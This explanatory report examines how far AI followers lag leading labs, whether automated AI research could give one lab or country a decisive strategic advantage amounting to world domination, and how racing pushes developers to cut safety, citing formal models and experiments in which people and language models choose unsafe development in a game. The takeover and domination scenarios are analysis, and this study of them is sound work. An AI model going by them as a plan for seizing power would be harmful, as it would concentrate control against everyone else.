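In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together, and OpenAI spent more still. Epoch AI thinks greater efficiency probably can't make up for a difference this large. If distillation let a follower match the leader's model using a quarter of the leader's compute, a follower with only a tenth would still need two and a half times as much as it has.

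Most of the big advances in language models, including reasoning, came from the labs with the most compute. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Small labs still have a reason to be inventive, because a risky idea costs them less to try than it costs a lab whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek, for example, has come up with several influential methods.

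A follower with a tenth of the compute can still match any particular model eventually, because the compute needed keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, the common estimate for progress in methods, a tenfold fall takes 25 months. If it falls 60-fold a year, the high estimate for followers who are catching up, a tenfold fall takes about seven months. Seven months is much closer to the measured lags, but this only weakly supports the 60-fold estimate, because that estimate also comes from comparing followers with the models they caught up with.

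By the same arithmetic, a twentyfold difference in compute would add about two months to the lag at the faster rate and about seven and a half at the slower. A wider compute gap would therefore set followers back by months, but they would not necessarily keep falling further behind. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap has been roughly steady so far, which would explain why the lag has been too.

The compute gap may now widen. American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Until recently, Chinese labs could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, a practice that Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, calls "the remote access loophole". Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing.

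Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. If Moonshot were still only two months behind at each release, releasing every 12 months instead of every six would raise its average lag from five months to eight.

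Nobody can yet see this effect in the data. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule came into force. Chinese labs may find other ways to rent chips or smuggle them in, and China may eventually make enough of its own. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but considered later changes much harder to predict. Leaders may gain a further advantage by using their compute to automate research.

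### Market share follows a different pattern

One company can lead an index of AI models for a long time while another leads the market. Anthropic did not have the top model on Epoch AI's index for most of the two years before June 2026. Yet it added more than $65 billion to its annual revenue from the general release of its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025 to August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI led the index for much of that time, but by the autumn of 2026 it had less revenue than Anthropic.

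Cloutier and colleagues' explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and the software around the model, while OpenAI and Google competed for the best scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on those tests, but users found Claude more reliable.

Revenue still goes mostly to companies near the top. Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly that now faces more competition. So being in the leading group appears to matter more for revenue than being first within it. A company that falls six months behind has to give customers another reason to choose it.

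For many followers, that reason is price. In September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open-weight. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. But that comparison leaves out ChatGPT, and cheaper tokens bring in less money.

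Lack of compute can also prevent a follower from selling a model that people want. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all. Releasing the weights lets companies with spare chips run the model. This spreads it far more widely than Moonshot could alone, but many customers then pay those companies instead of Moonshot.

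## Could AI that improves AI make a lead permanent?

Followers in AI stay within months of the leader largely because they can copy. Several researchers think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could change this. Whoever had the best AI would then also have the best AI researchers, and might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

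### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that someone's technology and other strengths would let them achieve "complete world domination", whether or not they try. He argues that the outcome depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, compared with the gap between rival projects, which usually reach a new technology months or years apart. If the change takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts, and could then stop the others. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

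Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slower change could have the same result. At some points since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be worth as much. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a company might keep one for a few years by hiding its discoveries.

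Kokotajlo later rejected the last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose Alder, one of the two imaginary labs, has made 300 discoveries that Birch hasn't, and Birch makes 100 a year, so Alder is three years ahead. If public research then lets both labs work ten times as fast, Birch needs less than four months to make the same 300 discoveries. The speed-up reduces the lead Alder needs to dominate, but it reduces Alder's actual lead by the same proportion.

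This correction applies only to progress that both labs share. If Alder's own secret discoveries cause the acceleration, Birch won't speed up until it makes them too. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing about 30% of the important research when the acceleration starts would probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson describes a peaceful route to the same position in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country with AGI could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. This extra feedback would make large economies grow faster than small ones.

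The table uses Davidson's formula, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The larger economy initially grows 5% a year and the smaller one 3.3%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely tend to grow together, like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If everyone got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates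 that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, especially in advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But the leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and at the growth rates he expects, it would recover quickly. Allies might also fear the precedent, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

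Davidson is much less sure that a leader could stop its technology from spreading. Announcements and distillation already help AI developers catch up, and rivals could take a robot apart to see how it works. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If German workers used American AI to learn to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

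A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong said that automated research would make secrets much easier to keep. If AI did all the work, no employee would know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could join the team. That would stop two of the ways knowledge now reaches rivals, but not distillation, which works on any model the leader sells.

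Even an enormous lead might end if technology has a limit, because followers would eventually reach that limit too. Davidson suggests that a leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space while ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could stay richer after its rivals matched its technology.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

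Tobias Sytsma, of the American research organisation RAND, put these arguments into equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In the model, two groups of countries compete, and the leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead grows faster than the follower can erode it.

The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is (*x*), how widely their economies use it (*z*), and how much hardware they have to run it (*h*). Each gap is in log units, so a gap of 1 means that the leader has 2.72 times as much as the follower. The income gap, *y*, is *x* + *z* when hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once the initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year as follows:

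- Technology: d*x*/d*t* = *sx* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- Deployment: d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* − *fz* − *τ* × (any amount by which *z* exceeds *h*)
- Hardware: d*h*/d*t* = *μy* − *gh*

The most important number is *s*, the effect of a technology gap on its own growth. If *s* is negative, copying closes the gap. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If *s* is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower. Other terms link the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. Using AI widely helps a country improve it (*β*), better AI has more uses (*ρ*), a richer country can buy more hardware (*μ*), and a hardware shortage holds back deployment (*τ*). The deployment and hardware gaps fade at the rates *f* and *g*.

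A positive *s* is enough to make the gap self-reinforcing. With plentiful hardware, this can also happen when *s* is negative, if *β* × *ρ* is greater than −*s* × *f*. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, because wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use.

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each fade at 20% a year on their own, so *s* is −0.2 and *f* is 0.2. Both gaps start at 0.5, which makes the leader's income 2.7 times the follower's. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, each gap at first loses 0.1 a year and regains only 0.05, and after 20 years the leader's income is 1.1 times the follower's. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, each gap at first regains 0.15 a year, more than it loses, so the gaps grow. After 20 years the leader's income is about 1,600 times the follower's.

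When hardware is scarce, a gap can grow because the leader spends its extra income on chips. With fast investment and a negative *s*, this happens if *β* × *μ* is greater than −*s* × (*g* − *μ*). Suppose the technology gap fades at 10% a year and the hardware gap at 20%. At Sytsma's highest value for *μ*, 0.1, *β* has to exceed only 0.1, but that *μ* means spending 10% of national output on AI hardware, as in a war. Goldman Sachs's estimate of $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026 is about 1% of world output. At a *μ* of 0.01, *β* would have to exceed 1.9, far above Sytsma's range of 0 to 1. A gap would therefore probably grow this way only with much larger investment than today's.

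### What the simulations count

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings. He varied the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded to higher productivity, and recorded the result after 20 simulated years.

| Head start | Gap eventually closes (fast / slow investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
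| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes how often the gap closes. This is because, in the equations, whether a gap grows or shrinks depends on the feedback rates, and the head start sets only its initial size. In the remaining runs, the gap grew but never reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

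Even a short head start can also create a large gap in wealth. At the middle of Sytsma's ranges, the leader gains half a log unit a year in technology and another half in deployment while its head start lasts. After two years, it would be about seven times as rich as the follower, even without feedback.

The percentages count settings, and Sytsma did not choose the settings according to how likely they are. He drew *s* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. Every such run diverges. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, were in this group. That is about 78% of the runs with a positive *s*, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who considers self-reinforcement less likely can reweight the results:

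| Chance that AI progress is self-reinforcing | Chance of a hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 62.5%, as in Sytsma's draws | 51% |

These figures still rely on Sytsma's ranges for everything else. He also assumes that AI can replace any worker and stays under human control, and he leaves out alliances and most trade. He describes the results as the behaviour of a competitive system under ideal conditions, and warns against reading them as forecasts.

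In the simulations, leads driven by self-reinforcing AI were harder to stop and typically grew faster. Once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, Sytsma let the follower obstruct the leader's research and hardware supply. Strong obstruction prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. A shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing AI took only three years.

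### Where the upper limit comes from

Sytsma based the lower limit of *s* on studies of how quickly research loses its value in ordinary industries. Nothing in history shows how high *s* could go, so for the upper limit of 0.50 he used Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), in which they asked what would happen if AI could do all of AI research.

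They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, or growing by 1.4 log units a year. Sytsma supposes that fully automating research would quadruple this rate. A leader with automated research would then gain an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 log units a year on a rival without it. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

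The one-quarter figure is an assumption. If only a tenth of the advantage survived copying, the upper limit would be 0.21, and about 41% of the draws, instead of 62.5%, would assume self-reinforcement.

The calculation also doesn't match the equation. In the calculation, the gap widens by about half a log unit a year, whatever its size. In the equation, Sytsma multiplies the same number by the gap, so a gap of 2 log units widens by 1 a year and a gap of 10 widens by 5. The two agree only when the gap is 1 log unit. With *s* at 0.5, the equation implies that a leader whose technology was 1.6 times as good would be more than 10³⁰ times as good ten years later, which is absurd. Sytsma notes that the gap would settle at a very large but finite size if copying became easier as the gap widened. His simulations are therefore better evidence about what could make a gap grow than about how large it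 would get.

### What could stop a software feedback loop?

Eth and Davidson focus on software because better algorithms can improve AI without new chip factories. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.6 times as much research as the last. With twice the researchers, the next doubling takes 1.6/2 = 80% as long, and progress speeds up. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research, the next one takes 25% longer, and progress slows down.

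Eth and Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of people working on it had grown. In their model, this means the loop of AI improving AI would speed up, and they expect it could produce far better AI within months. Davidson and Houlden add in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that the size of the change depends on how far software is from its limits.

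A more recent calculation, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI progress would not keep accelerating without further growth in compute or human researchers. The paper assumes that tripling research effort eventually triples the efficiency of AI algorithms, which adds about 7 points to the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. The paper estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, so 7 points would make research only about 1.9 times as productive.

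The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. At ten times, with nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But labs' research effort has probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. They think the 9% has been rising.

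A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. Suppose a lab keeps twice its rival's research effort from people and experiments, and neither learns from the other. By the same arithmetic, the lab would eventually have about five times its rival's algorithmic efficiency, compared with twice without the loop. Its advantage would then stop growing unless it widened its lead in people or compute.

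AI progress may be limited more by how many experiments a lab can run than by its supply of ideas. If testing an idea takes 100 chips for a week and a lab has 10,000 chips to spare, it can test only 100 ideas a week, however many AI researchers it runs. Better researchers might get round this by choosing more informative tests or running smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They found that it can do so easily in their main model, but hardly at all once they allowed for experiments that have to grow along with frontier models. A compute shortage would favour whichever lab owned the most chips, but would prevent it from pulling away through software alone.

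Some research tasks may still need people. Suppose a project takes ten days, and AI can speed up eight of them. Even infinitely fast AI leaves two days of human work, so the project can go at most five times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating gains in efficiency, which give a lab more AI research from the same chips, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that need a person. If AI could do half of the remaining human work in the example, the maximum speed-up would rise to tenfold. The model also allows for duplicated work, since a thousand AI researchers working in parallel may make some of the same discoveries.

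Acceleration may also be confined to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at work that customers pay for. A lab could then have a large and growing lead in AI research but only a modest one in income. Even within research, AI might quickly improve one part of training, after which further gains would depend on progress in another.

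### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

AI companies use far more AI in their own research than they did a year ago. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures discoveries. An engineer with an AI agent may write eight times as much code because code now takes less effort to write, and much of it may be tests that would not have been worth writing before.

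Researchers' own estimates are lower. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about fourfold gains with Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Agents are much better now, but it is no easier for people to judge their own speed. And if a fourfold gain applies to only half of the work in a project, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

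Direct tests show that AI can now do some of the thinking in AI research as well as the coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts recruited for the study. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

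That result weakens the argument that a shortage of compute will stop the loop. If it held across a lab's research, the lab could learn as much from 10,000 chips as it previously could from 23,000. But Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result is about experiments at the scale of frontier models, and eight test tasks can't show whether good choices save as much compute at that scale.

Kinniment and colleagues found similar results in METR's November report. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They were also improving at work that is harder to score, but still did badly at designing AI evaluations. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar split in the labs' own tests, where models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program but often fail at complex debugging. The loop may therefore already be strong in the parts of research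 that a computer can mark, with people still limiting the rest.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms matter this much, automated research could speed up the main source of progress. But an algorithm is easier to copy than a data centre, so a lead based on algorithms may be harder to keep, even if it is quicker to gain. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that better ideas can't yet replace experiments.

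METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had become 1.9 times as fast, which is the closest thing to a measure of how much AI progress has sped up. The estimate suggests that AI is already making a substantial difference, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more chips, because Anthropic was adding compute throughout.

### What a single lab would need

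A lab would find it harder to keep a lead than the leading country in Sytsma's model, because its rivals can hire its staff, buy chips from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors. Davidson thinks one company could conceivably outgrow the whole world, but considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI compute.

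The company would then have to build factories and machines before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company had $1 trillion of it and nine months to overtake everyone else, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. He now thinks faster growth is more plausible if a software explosion comes first. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene before a company became that powerful.

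Staying ahead of other labs would take much less. A lab's research would need to accelerate fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into a large capability gap before its rivals automated their own research. If the acceleration took several years, labs that are behind today would probably have time to automate their research too. If it took a few months, as Eth and Davidson think possible, some of them might still be using people for most of their research when it ended.

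The leader could gain time by keeping its best model for its own research. Measurements of how quickly followers catch up come mostly from a period when leaders sold their best models to almost anyone, so they may be a poor guide to how long a lab that stopped selling could stay ahead. But the lab would lose revenue just when it needed more compute for experiments. Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $895 billion, could keep its best model to itself for long only if investors or a government paid for it.

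## Does racing make competitors less careful?

If a lead of a few months could decide who controls advanced AI, a lab has a strong reason to skip anything that slows it down, including safety work. Racing already has this effect in structural biology, where scientists finish their work on the most promising proteins sooner but do it less well. Releasing a dangerous AI model may be impossible to undo, unlike a hurried protein experiment, which other teams can repeat.

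### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI works safely, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone.

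The result depends partly on enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy if a rival builds safe AI as if it had built it itself. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, each have a skill somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Neither knows its own skill or its rival's, and enmity is 1. If both are completely careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. But if Alder alone lowers its caution to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its chance of winning safely rises to about 54% (0.9 × 59.5%), so each lab has a reason to be less careful.

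Both labs keep cutting care until they reach 0.5. A further cut of 0.1 would again raise Alder's chance of winning to 59.5%, but lower its chance of winning safely from 25% to 24%. So both stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each is now half as likely to win safely as when both were completely careful.

The same reasoning works for *n* teams with enmity *e* and skills between 0 and *µ*. If every team has caution *s*, a team that cuts its caution by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when *s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so their caution is *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With five teams instead of two, caution in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

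Now suppose the labs can see each other's skill, and Alder has 0.8 to Birch's 0.6. Birch would score 0.6 if it took no precautions, so Alder can't raise its caution above 0.2 without risking losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If Birch's skill were 0.1, Alder could raise its caution to 0.7. Knowing that a race is close therefore makes it more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the model, depending on what the labs know.

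| Teams | Highest possible skill | Enmity | They know nothing | They know their own skill | They know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When skill varies more, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins, so teams are more careful. They are also more careful when enmity is lower. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but not always. For example, if teams know only their own skill, enmity is 0.5 and skill ranges from 0 to 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In that case, only low-skill teams take risks, and such a team is less likely to win against more competitors.

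Competitors who know the race is close are in a dangerous position. AI labs have some evidence that their race is close, because they can test each other's public models within days and the best models get very similar scores. But they can't see each other's unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a team may know its resources but not how hard the remaining problems are, and so not know its own chances.

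The model probably exaggerates the pressure by assuming a single finishing line. A lab that releases a new AI system every couple of months can lose one contest and win the next, so it has less reason to take risks with any one release. The pressure increases if a lab thinks the next release will decide everything, as it might if AI research were about to accelerate sharply.

### Do more firms make a race more dangerous?

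*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to AGI, here meaning AI that at least matches people at mental work. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

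When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Suppose five labs are equally likely to win the race, and AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner. Each lab has an existing business worth $60 billion, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it. Each lab then expects to gain 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $10 billion and lose 0.5 × $60 billion = $30 billion, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

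But if one lab drops out, the other four carry on. If the chance of catastrophe falls only to 48%, the lab that left still expects to lose $29 billion and can no longer win the prize. It would do better to stay in, with an expected loss of $20 billion. With only two labs and a 30% chance of catastrophe, each would expect to gain $35 billion and lose $18 billion, so both would want AGI built.

Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it competed, so it "may as well participate". This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. A firm in this position might also sincerely want rules that slow everyone down, since it would gain from them.

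In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A cautious government project can sometimes help, because private firms may become more cautious in response. This partly answers the objection that a careful new lab only adds another competitor.

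Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion in an earlier model. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk are stable, and everyone ends up at the same level. One economist worked on both models, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions. The claim that five labs are more dangerous than three is therefore less secure than the claim that a race is more dangerous than a single developer.

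### How much faster do racing labs go?

Gan estimates how much a race might shorten AI development and reduce safety. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each advance, but it also keeps dangerous AI systems in use for more months.

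| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under the best common rule for them | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
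| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before labs accept it, both under a common rule and in a race. The danger is roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because labs lose that much by getting their money a month later. Racing labs need a reduction of *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the 0.25% monthly loss from waiting. *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

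With three labs, a *κ* of 7.5% a month and a *π* of 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The 0.75% is three times the loss from waiting, because each lab takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. The 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

But part of this result follows from how Gan set up the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and chose the value of *κ* that made them do so. Since the other reasons for speed accounted for only 0.75%, the contest had to account for the rest.

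The share of the added risk that the contest explains also depends on when the contest is removed in the calculation. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it once the labs already take full account of the danger from their own research closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but it falls to 44% if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

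If the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development is below about 12%, labs in the model would spend at least half their compute on capability research even without a contest, simply because they dislike waiting and ignore most of the danger they add. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%, although those figures are not specifically about development at full speed. Real labs may therefore be hurrying partly because they think the danger is small, which would count as an effect of rivalry in the model.

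One lab can't achieve much alone in this model. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, but in Gan's model rivals may speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

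Extra safety work reduces risk less than it could, because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. If each lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be about 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, will not slow the race.

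If all labs published their findings immediately, they would also slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns knowing a rival's position. A lab with that knowledge can tell how close the race is, whereas sharing the technology removes the lead it was racing for.

### People in a simulated race

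Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under the pressure of a race. Pairs of participants played rival companies online. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

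Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or shared them in a tie. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10% for 98 participants, 60% for 105 and 90% for 138. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

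| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, choosing the unsafe option in a single round could raise a player's expected earnings by two thirds if the rival stayed safe. But if both players chose it every round, they lost nearly everything.

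Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose unsafe development. The regressions suggest that unsafe choices were somewhat more common when the maximum risk was 10%, although one of the paper's captions gives the reverse.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team becomes less careful, step by step, because the other has.

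The finding in the paper's title is weaker. People who were behind chose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. But when Fernández Domingos and Han controlled for other influences, this difference was clear only after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development. Players who had just chosen unsafe development were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

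Both patterns came from exploring the data after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Everyone in the study had a rival, so it can't show how careful people would have been without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm millions of people who had no say. People might be more careful in that case, or less careful because most of the harm would fall on others.

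### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The models behaved very differently from each other:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

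GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but that doesn't mean it played like a person. People ranged from very careful to very reckless, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. The rival's last move best predicted what people would do, but this was true of only some models.

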